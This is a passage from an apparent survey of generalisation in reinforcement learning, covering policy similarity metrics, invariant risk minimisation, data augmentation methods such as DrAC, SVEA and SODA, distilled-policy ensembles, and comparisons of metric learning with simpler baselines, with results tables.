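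Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of this example. They also point out the reverse error, in which two situations have the same rewards but require different actions. Their policy similarity metric therefore compares optimal actions:

d*(x, y) = D(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ · W(P*(· | x), P*(· | y))

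π* is the optimal policy and P* is the distribution of next states under it. D is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ (with a suitable generalisation for random policies and continuous actions). In the example, the two starts are now at distance 0, and the first start and the second midpoint are at least 1 apart.

They developed the metric partly on a jumping task. The agent sees an image, moves right towards an obstacle and must jump at exactly the right distance from it. The obstacle's position and the height of the floor vary between contexts. If the agent is equally far from the obstacle in two images, the same sequence of actions is best in both, so d* is 0. If it should jump now in one and a step later in the other, the best actions differ on two successive steps, so d* is 1 + γ = 1.9, again with γ at 0.9. Bisimulation instead matched images in which the agent was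 equally far from its starting point, although it may need to jump in one and keep walking in the other.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer actions. Suppose that, in a new context, the policy copied the best action from the most similar training observation. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the discounted number of wrong actions from then on would be at most

(1 + γ) / (1 − γ) × d*

where d* is the distance to that first match. No such bound holds for bisimulation. With γ at 0.9 the multiplier is 19, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.53. It also cannot serve as a recipe, because computing d* for a new context requires the optimal policy there. It justifies using the metric in training, where good policies are available.

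To train an encoder, the researchers first obtain a good policy for each training context and record its trajectories. In a deterministic game, they can compute d* between moments on two trajectories by working backwards from the end. A contrastive loss then pulls the features of each observation towards those of its closest match in the other context and pushes them away from the rest, less strongly for observations that nearly match. The resulting features are called policy similarity embeddings (PSEs).

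The jumping task has 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which makes 286 contexts. Agarwal and colleagues trained policies on 18 contexts and tested them on the other 268. The policies learned by imitating the optimal actions, so every method had the same demonstrations. The data augmentation passed each image through a random filter that changed its colours and textures. The table gives the percentage of test contexts solved, averaged over 100 runs.

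| Method | Mostly interpolation | Mostly extrapolation | Random training contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight decay | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| PSEs | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Data augmentation | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Data augmentation and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Data augmentation and PSEs | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

PSEs clearly outperformed standard regularisation in two of the three settings and improved on data augmentation in all three. Adding bisimulation to data augmentation lowered the scores, as one would expect if bisimulation matches the wrong images. The contrastive loss was as important to the result as the comparison of actions. An encoder trained to reproduce the policy similarity metric with a squared loss like DBC's solved only 17.5% of the interpolation contexts, even with data augmentation.

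A variant of the task shows why learning what to ignore, instead of fixing it in advance, can be useful. The agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. The random filters made the colours hard to tell apart, so data augmentation reduced success on new red obstacles. PSEs did better because they learn different features for red and green obstacles, which require different actions. This avoids the mistake made in Box-World, where colour was removed, and nobody has to know beforehand that colour matters.

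Optimal demonstrations are rarely available outside such small games, but rough policies may suffice. In the jumping task, the similarities remained useful when Agarwal and colleagues computed them from policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, although the agent still imitated correct actions. They then tested PSEs with reinforcement learning on six simulated robot tasks, using previously trained policies in place of optimal ones. The agents trained with two background videos and were tested with 30 new ones. PSEs raised the average test score on all six tasks, by between 2% and 29%, over a data augmentation method that started from the same policies. The smallest gains were within the variation between runs, but the larger ones, such as from 709 to 829 in walking, exceeded it.

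### Looking for causes

A third approach compares the variables within an observation instead of whole situations. It relies on the principle from causal inference that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes persists when something else in the system changes, whereas a correlation without causation may not. Each training context serves as an experiment in which something has changed. Peters and colleagues used this principle in 2016 for invariant causal prediction, which searches for variables whose relation to a target is the same in every experiment.

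Zhang and colleagues applied the method to block MDPs. Their algorithm first finds the causes of the reward, then the causes of those causes, and continues until no new variables appear. It includes indirect causes because they affect future rewards. In CartPole, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but future rewards also depend on how fast both are moving. Under the paper's assumptions, the complete set of causes preserves the rewards and dynamics of every context.

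They tried the algorithm on a system with three variables. Each of the first two equalled its own previous value plus noise, while the third equalled the second's previous value plus noise. After training on three contexts with different noise, the algorithm kept the first two variables and dropped the third. The test contexts forced the third variable to new values. A linear predictor that used only the selected variables made no additional errors, while the errors of one that used all three could grow without limit. Even a weight of 0.01 on the third variable changes the prediction by 10 if the variable is set to 1,000.

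The search takes exponentially longer as variables are added, since 20 variables already have more than a million subsets, and it assumes linear relationships. For images, Zhang and colleagues therefore train a neural network with one encoder for features that all contexts share and another for features specific to each context. A classifier tries to identify the context from the shared features. The training objective is to minimise

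J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H(C(φ(x)))

J_D is the error in predicting the next image, J_R is the error in predicting the reward, and H is the uncertainty of the classifier C. The two α values set the balance between the terms. The last term works like IDAAC's discriminator, with the context in place of time. It can remove useful information if the agent reaches different states in different contexts. For example, if a robot falls over more often in one room, its posture helps identify the room.

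When trained with two background colours, the network predicted a simulated robot's movement against new colours better than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one training colour, it could not separate the background from the rest. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a cart had to swing a pole upright. Zhang and colleagues added a misleading copy of the state to the observation, multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The true state contained a little noise and the copy did not, so the copy was more precise during training. Their method had a much smaller generalisation gap than SAC trained on the pooled contexts. This is expected if the method ignores the copy, but a smaller gap does not by itself establish a higher test return.

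### One policy that is optimal in every context

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over variables with a constraint in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The aim is to find features φ and a predictor w such that, given those features, w is the best predictor in every training context:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_w̄ R_e(w̄ ∘ φ) for every context e

R_e is the prediction error in context e, and w ∘ φ means applying φ and then w.

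Suppose the maze's marker shows the correct branch 90% of the time in one context and 80% in another, while a partly blocked view of the passages shows it 75% of the time in both. The best predictor based on the marker gives the marked branch a probability of 0.9 in the first context and 0.8 in the second, so no single predictor based on the marker is best in both. The best predictor based on the passages gives 0.75 in both, so it satisfies the constraint. The method therefore has lower training accuracy but uses a relation that stays the same across the two contexts. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main guarantee for contexts outside training covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training contexts.

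Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. Their method, IPO, replaces the predictor with a policy and the error with the return:

maximise Σ_d R_d(π ∘ Φ), subject to π ∈ argmax_π̄ R_d(π̄ ∘ Φ) for every context d

Φ is the representation, and R_d is the average return in training context d. The same action rule must achieve the highest possible R_d in every training context, given the information Φ retains.

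This constraint can be weaker than the one on predictions, because an action does not show how confident the policy is. In both maze contexts, the best way to use the marker is to follow it, so a policy that follows it satisfies the constraint and also gets more reward than one that uses the passages. To rule out this policy, training would need to include a context in which the marker is usually wrong.

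The constrained problem is hard to solve directly, so IPO uses a reformulation from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). Each training context has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of these policies. The algorithm updates the policies in turn, changing each one to improve the average policy's return in its context while the others stay fixed. Under mild technical conditions, the points at which no such change would improve the return correspond to policies that satisfy the constraint, though the algorithm may not reach one. In two of their three experiments, Sonar and colleagues did not train Φ but set it to pass on the whole observation, leaving the policies to ignore what was irrelevant.

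The first experiment used Song and colleagues' linear control problem, with 1,000 distracting numbers in each observation. The table shows the cost in new contexts (lower is better). The two-layer policy is Song and colleagues' product of matrices, and the last row is the lowest possible cost for a policy that receives only the state.

| Method | 2 training contexts | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
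| Two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Optimum | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

With two training contexts, IPO removed about 29% of the excess cost of ordinary training, and with ten it removed about 70%. When there were only 100 distracting numbers, the two-layer policy did better than IPO. Agarwal and colleagues later compared their metric with IPO on this problem. With two training contexts, merging the states that were equivalent under the metric gave nearly optimal results, while IPO still relied heavily on the distracting numbers. The metric uses information about which actions are optimal in training, whereas IPO has to learn this.

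In the second experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. IPO's average test score was 0.85, against 0.80 for PPO. This difference could be due to chance, because PPO's results varied so much between its ten runs. IPO's results were much more consistent.

In the third experiment, a robot that opened doors with a hook was trained with hinge friction of 0 and 0.1 and tested with friction between 1.1 and 1.5. IPO succeeded more often than PPO at every level, but only by two to four percentage points, a small gap compared with the differences between runs. The policies' behaviour is better evidence. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while PPO learned in three of its five runs to push with the outside of the hook, which works when the hinge moves easily but is less reliable when it is stiff.

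### What has to vary in training

The first part of Kirk and colleagues' condition for learned invariances is that the test varies in the same factors as training. This matters because the methods learn what to ignore from differences between training contexts. A robot that trains in kitchens with different wallpaper but a fixed camera has no pairs of images that show the same scene from different angles. The bisimulation distance between two such images is zero by definition, but the encoder was never trained to match it. Its response to a new camera angle is therefore uncertain, however well it ignores wallpaper.

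The jumping task illustrates the second part, that test values are not far from those in training. In the extrapolation setting, PSEs without data augmentation did no better than dropout and weight decay. Even with augmentation, the agent solved only contexts close to its training contexts, although both relevant factors, obstacle position and floor height, had varied in training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' poor extrapolation. The right comparison can identify distance from the obstacle as the feature that matters, but the encoder still has to measure that distance in an unfamiliar image.

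In the door experiment, the highest test friction was fifteen times the highest training value, but PPO also opened 78% of the test doors, so most of the extrapolation did not come from a learned invariance. DBC's transfer from drifting circles to natural videos is more likely to have come from one. The new backgrounds looked very different, but the circles had already moved across much of the image, which may have forced the encoder to discard changes anywhere in the background.

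## Whether data augmentation adds similarity or teaches invariance

Data augmentation creates matching observations by altering existing ones, so methods that learn invariances do not have to work out which observations match. If a designer recolours an image of a kitchen, both versions show the same dishes, so the same action is right in both. Common alterations include cropping or shifting the image, covering part of it with a block, converting it to greyscale and changing its colours. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves most shapes visible. Unlike domain randomisation, data augmentation does not require an adjustable simulator.

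The survey's two descriptions of augmentation imply different limits on when it helps. If augmentation works by making training images resemble test images, it should help only with test-time changes that look like the augmentations. But if it teaches the policy that colour is irrelevant, the policy might also ignore colours that no augmentation produced.

### Two ways to write the loss

Suppose the policy outputs a single number, such as a steering angle, and the right output for an image is t. Let x be its output for the original image and y its output for the altered one. On the similarity reading, the altered image is one more training example:

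loss = ½(x − t)² + ½(y − t)²

On the invariance reading, the policy learns the task from the original, and a penalty with weight α discourages any difference between the outputs:

loss = (x − t)² + α(x − y)²

The two are closer than they look, because the first loss is equal to

((x + y)/2 − t)² + ¼(x − y)²

Training on altered images with unchanged targets therefore already penalises differences between the outputs. If the target t is 1 and the outputs are 1.2 and 0.8, their average is right, so the whole loss of 0.04 comes from the difference between them.

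An explicit penalty is still useful because the designer can set its strength separately, and because it does not involve t, so it works even where nobody knows the right action. But a policy that gives the same output for every image incurs no penalty, so the main objective has to rule out such a policy. Both losses constrain the policy only for the alterations used in training.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, added an explicit penalty to PPO. Their method, DrAC, maximises

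J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V)

where, for an observation o and its altered version f(o),

G_π = D_KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | f(o))) and G_V = (V(o) − V(f(o)))²

J_PPO is the usual objective, π gives the action probabilities and V is the predicted return. If the policy chooses between jumping and walking, and jumps with probability 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 on the altered one, G_π is about 0.37. It is zero when the probabilities are the same for both images.

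### Why augmentation is harder than in image classification

To use data augmentation, the designer has to know that an alteration leaves the correct action unchanged, which is the kind of knowledge an inductive bias requires. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a frame from a platform game can move the coin from the right to the left while the recorded action is still "move right". Training on that pair teaches the agent to run away from the coin. Converting frames to greyscale would do similar harm in Box-World, where the agent has to match keys to locks by colour.

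It is hard to guess which alterations will help. On Procgen, Raileanu and colleagues found that cropping was best in eight of the sixteen games. Ninja and Jumper look alike, but colour changes worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. With the best of eight alterations for each game, DrAC's average test score was 138, on a scale where PPO scores 100. With an alteration drawn at random for each update, it was only 103.

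They automated the choice by treating it as a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm records the agent's recent training return after updates with each augmentation. It then picks the augmentation with the highest score, which is its average return plus a bonus that is larger if it has rarely been tried. This version scored 140, which matched choosing the best augmentation in advance. Because it relies on training return, it would not detect an augmentation that hides something only the test levels require.

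Even an alteration that preserves the right action can upset the learning algorithm. PPO's correction for slightly outdated data uses the ratio

π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

PPO's objective uses the ratio π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o), which should be 1 before the policy has changed. If altered images replace the originals, the numerator becomes π_new(a | f(o)). An action with probability 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on the altered one then has a ratio of 0.25, although the policy is the same. In three Procgen games, replacing the images with greyscale or randomly filtered ones made agents much worse than PPO without augmentation. DrAC used the same alterations and did as well as PPO or better, because its main objective uses only the original images.

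With a well-chosen alteration, simple replacement works much better. The scores below are averages over the sixteen games, with ten runs per method.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Altered images replace the originals | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, penalty on predicted return only | 108.2 | 115.4 |
| DrAC, penalty on action probabilities only | 117.7 | 126.6 |
| DrAC, both penalties | 119.6 | 138.1 |

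Replacement alone gave 31 of DrAC's 38 points of improvement in the test. The other seven are less certain because the standard deviation was about 10.

Raileanu and colleagues also measured invariance directly. They replaced the backgrounds in observations from training levels with backgrounds from other Procgen games, then compared the policy's action probabilities before and after. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities, was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 with simple replacement and 0.16 for DrAC with automatic selection. Simple replacement therefore made the policy less sensitive to backgrounds without any explicit penalty, which is consistent with the algebra. The new backgrounds were not among the alterations used in training, so the effect extended somewhat beyond the training images.

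Augmentation causes a different problem for algorithms based on Q-learning, which learn a function Q(o, a), the return to expect after taking action a given observation o. The target for each update is the reward plus the discount factor γ times the highest Q in the next observation o′. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) point out in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* that altering o′ makes this target noisy. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the highest Q is 10 for the original image, but 6 or 14 for altered versions. The target should be 9, but it becomes 5.4 or 12.6. Because the network learns from its own predictions, such errors can feed into later targets and make training diverge.

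They also describe a problem they call over-regularisation. When the network cannot fit the altered images well, those images dominate the updates and make its estimates worse for the originals too. As with dropout, this can also worsen the data the agent collects, which does not happen with image classifiers.

### Separating the task from the strong alterations

Kirk and colleagues say a common response to these difficulties is to learn the task with little or no randomisation and use other training to make the visual features robust.

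SVEA, the method that Hansen and colleagues propose, computes the target q from the unaltered next image. The network then learns to predict q from both versions of the current image:

loss = ½(Q(o, a) − q)² + ½(Q(f(o), a) − q)²

This is the similarity loss again, including its implicit penalty of ¼(Q(o, a) − Q(f(o), a))². The policy trains only on original images, but it becomes robust indirectly because it shares an encoder with Q.

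SODA, introduced by Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, keeps strongly altered images out of reinforcement learning altogether. Between reinforcement learning updates, it trains the encoder to minimise

‖ẑ − z*‖²

Here z* is the feature vector of the original image, computed by a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and ẑ is a prediction of z* from the altered image. The method scales both to length 1. This applies the invariance reading to features instead of actions. An encoder that gave every image the same features would make the loss zero, but the policy also uses the encoder and could not learn from such features.

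*SECANT* (2021) separates learning the task from learning to handle strong augmentation. An expert policy first learns the task by reinforcement learning with random cropping, a weak alteration. A new student network then learns to copy the expert while receiving strongly altered images. Copying is supervised learning, so the student has fixed targets and needs neither PPO's ratio nor a noisy estimate of future reward. This fits the similarity reading because the altered images are ordinary training examples with known answers.

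Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA and SODA on five simulated control tasks. Agents trained in one fixed environment, and the tests introduced either new colours or video backgrounds. The baseline is SAC with small random image shifts. "Overlay" blends each observation equally with a photograph from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. The scores are test returns averaged over the five tasks, calculated from their results.

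| Method | New colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, overlay | 889 | 848 |

Random convolution helped much more with new colours than with videos. With SODA, it improved the video score by only five points. In one walking task, SVEA with random convolution scored 612 on videos, while the baseline scored 682, though the spreads overlap. Learning to ignore colour evidently did not teach these agents to ignore moving shapes, so the results mostly support the view that augmentation adds similarity. Overlay helped with both changes, probably because blending in a photograph adds unfamiliar shapes and changes the colour of almost every pixel.

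In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, augmentation added similarity even more literally. The arm had to reach a mark, and the 25 test environments varied the colours, lighting, background and camera position. Without strong augmentation, the agent succeeded in 100% of training attempts and 60% of test attempts. When random convolution altered all the images in its updates, those figures were 59% and 77%. Hansen and colleagues suggest that it did worse in training because it had learned only from altered images. The augmentation had moved its training data towards the test environments and away from the original one. SVEA, which learns from both original and altered images, succeeded in 100% of training attempts and 89% of test attempts.

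When the arm had to push a cube, SVEA's success rate in testing was 48%, compared with 26% without strong augmentation and 12% with simple replacement. The test environments included new camera positions, which random convolution does not imitate, and the averages do not show how much the augmentation helped with those positions.

Augmentation can also make up for an inductive bias that a network lacks. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, whereas a vision transformer divides the image into patches and has to learn more of the relations between them. In the walking task with new colours, a transformer scored 94 when trained with only small shifts and 877 with SVEA and random convolution, compared with 760 for the convolutional network.

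### A theorem that connects the two readings

A student like SECANT's can learn from any state for which the teacher supplies an action. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) ask which states it should learn from. They study distillation, in which a new network copies an already trained policy. Their theorem shows how training the student on more of the possible situations can make it approximately invariant.

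The theorem applies when the test differs from training by a symmetry, such as a rotation. Let G be all the transformations that can occur, and B the smaller set that occurs in training. Both must be groups, meaning that combining or undoing their transformations never leads outside the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, for example. With probability at least 1 − ε, the student's lost return in the test contexts is at most

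M × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

where M = L_R / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))).

- Lost return is the best possible expected return minus the student's.
- κ measures how poorly B covers G. It is the distance from the worst-covered transformation in G to its nearest neighbour in B, and it is zero if training includes every transformation.
- N is the number of students. Each starts from different random weights, and the final policy averages their outputs.
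- C₁ depends on the network architecture, the distillation data and the states that the best policy visits in the test. C₂ also depends on the distribution of initial weights and on ε.
- M converts errors in the action into lost return. L_R, L_T and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the next state and the student's action can change between nearby situations.

The proof has four steps:

1. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that an infinite number of infinitely wide networks, trained on data containing every transformation in B, have an average output that changes by at most κ times a constant under any transformation in G.
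2. After distillation, this average matches the teacher on every training state. The teacher is optimal there, and each test state is a transformed training state with the same right action, so the average is at most κ times a constant from the right action in the test.
3. Averaging only N networks adds an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
4. The smoothness assumptions turn the remaining error in the actions into a limit on lost return.

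The students only train on more states, which is the similarity approach, with no invariance penalty. Yet the bound works by limiting how much their average action depends on the transformation. The bound also covers transformations that never occurred in training, if similar ones did.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The teacher must be optimal in the training contexts, though it can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. The distillation data must contain every state the teacher visits in those contexts, along with every version of that state under B. The networks must be infinitely wide, and each outputs a single number. Finally, γL_T(1 + L_π) must be below 1. If γ is 0.99 and L_T is 1, so that nearby states need not move closer together, L_π must be below about 0.01, and the student's action could hardly vary with the state.

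C₁ also depends on the data, so adding rotations lowers κ but does not necessarily lower the whole bound by the same proportion. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining a mechanism than for predicting a score, which is why Weltevrede and colleagues tested its recommendations with ordinary networks.

### Rotating a robot arm

In their main example, a simulated arm with two joints has to move its hand to a goal. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the goal, and the arm always starts in the same pose relative to the goal. The student receives the coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand, and outputs the turning forces at the two joints. Rotating the whole scene changes the coordinates but not the correct forces.

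Training uses two, four or eight evenly spaced shoulder positions, while the test allows any position. The test positions farthest from the training positions lie halfway between two neighbouring ones, at an angle δ from each, which gives κ = 2 sin(δ/2). With four training positions, δ is 45 degrees and κ is about 0.77. The returns below are averages over 20 runs.

| Training rotations | κ | Policies averaged | Training return | Test return |
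|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

All the students copied the teacher almost equally well in training, but their test returns differed greatly. Better coverage reduced the gap from 0.78 with two rotations to 0.39 with four and 0.05 with eight. Averaging 100 policies at four rotations reduced it to 0.19, so doubling the rotations helped more. This fits the theorem, in which averaging reduces only the error from random initial weights, although more rotations also meant more training data.

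A second experiment also varied the arm's starting pose. Each of the four training contexts had its own shoulder position and a random pose, and the test drew both at random. Weltevrede and colleagues compared three distillation datasets:

| Dataset | Starting situations | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contexts | 4 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Every original pose at every shoulder position | 16 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
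| Original contexts and 12 new random poses | 16 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

The second dataset contains exact rotated copies, as the theorem requires, but the third does not. They helped about equally, with a difference of 0.01 that is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08. The improvement therefore did not depend on exact symmetry, and Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that applying the theorem in practice amounts to training on more diverse data.

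Even so, the two datasets may have helped for different reasons. The symmetric one repeated four poses at four angles, which could teach the students that rotation does not matter. The random one contained sixteen different poses, so it covered more of the poses in the test. The equal scores show that a designer can get the benefit of augmentation here without knowing the symmetry, but not whether the students learned the same thing. Most of the generalisation gap remained with either dataset.

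The students in this experiment learned only from the teacher's behaviour at the four training positions. But the teacher had trained on the full range of contexts, including those in the test, and no such teacher would be available in a real zero-shot problem.

### More varied states without a known symmetry

Weltevrede and colleagues then used Four Rooms, a grid world with no obvious symmetry for the policy to learn. The agent has to go through doorways to reach a goal. The positions of the doorways and the goal vary, as do the agent's starting position and direction. The teacher trained on 200 layouts for eight million steps, using PPO with a period of exploration at the start of each episode. It scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new layouts.

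The researchers distilled the teacher on 500,000 states from one of three sources. The first contained only states from the teacher's usual episodes. For the second, an exploring policy moved the agent for up to 49 steps before the teacher took over, and the researchers kept only the states reached after that point. The third combined equal numbers of states from the teacher's usual episodes and the exploring policy.

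Both of the more varied datasets produced students that generalised significantly better than those trained on the usual episodes. Averaging ten students improved the test return for every dataset. Ten students trained on the second dataset did significantly better on new layouts than their teacher. Collecting that dataset added only about 12% to the teacher's environment steps. The increase in computing time was proportionally larger, because ten distillation runs of about ten minutes each took almost as long as the teacher's two hours of training.

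The mixed dataset helped only when the students copied the teacher's action probabilities in every state, including those the exploring policy had reached. Students that copied the dataset's recorded actions instead did considerably worse than students trained on the other datasets, because half of those actions came from the exploring policy, which ignored the goal.

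## Whether learned invariances improve on simpler training

Data augmentation and distillation can make a policy less sensitive to irrelevant changes even when no term in the loss penalises that sensitivity. Methods that learn an invariance add such a term, which takes extra computation. DBC, for example, trains its encoder to match bisimulation distances, and each update takes about twice as long as in plain SAC when the observations are images. The added term is therefore only worth using if it improves on what augmentation and distillation already achieve.

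We can rarely tell from returns alone whether learned invariances improve on simpler training. DBC's code adds three losses to the encoder's reinforcement learning loss: the bisimulation loss and the errors in predicting the reward and the next features. If DBC outperforms SAC, any of the three could be responsible. Luo and colleagues tried to separate their effects by comparing two simpler baselines with five metric-learning methods, which train an encoder to match a distance like the one in the bisimulation loss. They ran 370 combinations of task and noise on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite. The agent received the robot's state as a list of numbers in 20 tasks and images in 14.

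### A baseline that only makes predictions

One baseline is SAC with no additional loss. The other, DeepMDP, adds two:

J_reward = (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)²

J_next = −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

Here φ(x) denotes the features of observation x, a is the action, r is the reward and x′ is the next observation. The learned models R̂ and P̂ predict the reward and the next features. The second loss is usually called self-prediction because its target is the encoder's own output. Training treats that target as fixed, so the encoder cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

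DeepMDP never compares two situations, but its self-prediction can still discourage irrelevant features. The current observation doesn't help predict fresh random noise, so an encoder that keeps the noise makes larger prediction errors. This effect is probably weaker when the distraction is a video, which is more predictable.

DBC, as tested here, has the same two prediction losses as DeepMDP plus the bisimulation loss, so the difference between them is close to a direct test of that loss. The other four methods estimate or represent the distance differently:

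- DBC-normed limits the length of the feature vectors.
- MICo pairs possible next states at random instead of finding the cheapest way to match them.
- SimSR scales all feature vectors to length 1, measures the angle between them and also uses self-prediction.
- RAP corrects the reward differences for randomness in the policy's actions.

### The noise and the denoising factor

In the state-based tasks, Luo and colleagues added between 2 and 128 random numbers to the robot's state. In a harder version they multiplied the state and the noise by a fixed random matrix, so that every input mixed the two. The matrix can be inverted, so no information is lost. In the image tasks they replaced the background, which fills between 93% and 99.7% of the picture, with random pixels or with a still image or video in grey or colour.

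With unchanged noise, the training and test noise come from the same distribution, so the agent must learn despite a distraction but meets no new kind of context. Changed noise tests generalisation because the test images or videos were absent from training.

Besides the return, the researchers measured how well each encoder ignored noise. Let Neg be the average distance between the features of two unrelated observations, and Pos the average distance between the features of two observations that show the same state with different noise. The denoising factor is

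DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If unrelated observations are 0.8 apart and equivalent ones 0.2 apart, DF is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. DF is 1 for an encoder that removes all the noise and 0 for one that places equivalent observations as far apart as unrelated ones. A high value does not guarantee useful features, because an encoder that kept a robot's position but discarded its speed would also score 1.

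### Results with unchanged noise

The table shows average returns out of 1,000, calculated from the study's results for individual tasks. The state-based column is for 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8, the largest tested.

| Method | State, strong noise | Image, plain | Image, grey video | Image, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 502 | 675 | 654 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 661 | 529 |
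| DBC | 304 | 513 | 288 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 692 | 481 | 465 |
| MICo | 552 | 707 | 709 | 526 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 726 | 618 |
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 649 | 564 |

DBC did worst in every column, even with a plain background. It had done better than DeepMDP in the motorway experiment, but that comparison was much smaller. Luo and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Tomar and colleagues, in which a baseline much like DeepMDP outperformed DBC on images with distractions.

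Grey videos, the usual test for these methods, lowered SAC's score by only 21 points and DeepMDP's by 38. DBC lost 225 points and DBC-normed 211, although both were designed to ignore such backgrounds. Most methods did much worse with random pixels than with grey videos. Small differences between the image averages mean little, because each task had only five runs and the results often varied by hundreds of points.

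RAP did best on images, but its metric was probably not the reason. Luo and colleagues used the settings in RAP's published code, which multiply the angle between two feature vectors by one millionth. They note that this almost disables metric learning. With grey videos, nearly all of RAP's lead over DeepMDP also came from one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. RAP scored 972 on that task and DeepMDP scored 187.

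SimSR's lead in the state-based tasks is much larger and more consistent, so it is the best case for metric learning in these results.

### Layer normalisation and self-prediction

SimSR also rescales its features, which the baselines did not do in the state-based tasks. To test how much this mattered, Luo and colleagues added layer normalisation to every method on six of those tasks. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each observation's features, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The averages below are again calculated from individual task results under the strongest noise.

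| Method | Without layer normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without learning a metric. On the harder of two tasks where a robot finger must turn an object, its return rose from 168 to 926, compared with 917 for SimSR. A likely reason is that an encoder can reduce the self-prediction loss by shrinking all its features, and layer normalisation prevents this by roughly fixing their length. SimSR's features already had a fixed length, so it gained nothing from the change. Removing the self-prediction loss confirmed that SimSR's success also depended heavily on it.

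To isolate the effect of the metric, the next experiment used a SAC agent to collect data and trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. The encoder had no influence on the agent, so every method learned from similar data and their denoising factors are comparable. The metric losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did by itself. Layer normalisation helped self-prediction considerably but the metric losses only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor.

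This is strong evidence that these metric losses add little once an encoder uses self-prediction and layer normalisation. But the evidence comes from six state-based tasks with unchanged noise, so the losses may still help with new backgrounds.

### Results with changed backgrounds

Luo and colleagues tested new backgrounds on all 14 image tasks. Every method generalised poorly when the background was a still image, whether grey or colour. The methods generalised better with video backgrounds, though colour videos caused a much larger drop than grey ones. SAC and DeepMDP remained competitive throughout. With grey videos, even SAC lost little return on new clips, so there was little for a metric loss to improve.

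The failure with still images is weak evidence against learned invariances. Each run used one image throughout training, so the agent never saw the same situation against two backgrounds, and a method that compares situations had no variation to learn from. The video results are a fairer test because each run trained on four or five clips and was tested on new ones.

However, all the clips showed driving, so the test backgrounds resembled the training ones. The study did not repeat DBC's earlier transfer from drifting circles to natural videos, which involved a larger change. It also left out policy similarity embeddings, which compare actions instead of rewards. The negative result therefore applies to reward-based distances under moderate background changes.

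### The same comparison in supervised learning

Researchers had already found a similar result in image classification. In domain generalisation, a classifier learns from several kinds of images, or domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is then tested on another, such as sketches. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training images and minimises the average error. Specialised methods add a penalty or constraint, often to make the features or the best predictor the same in every domain.

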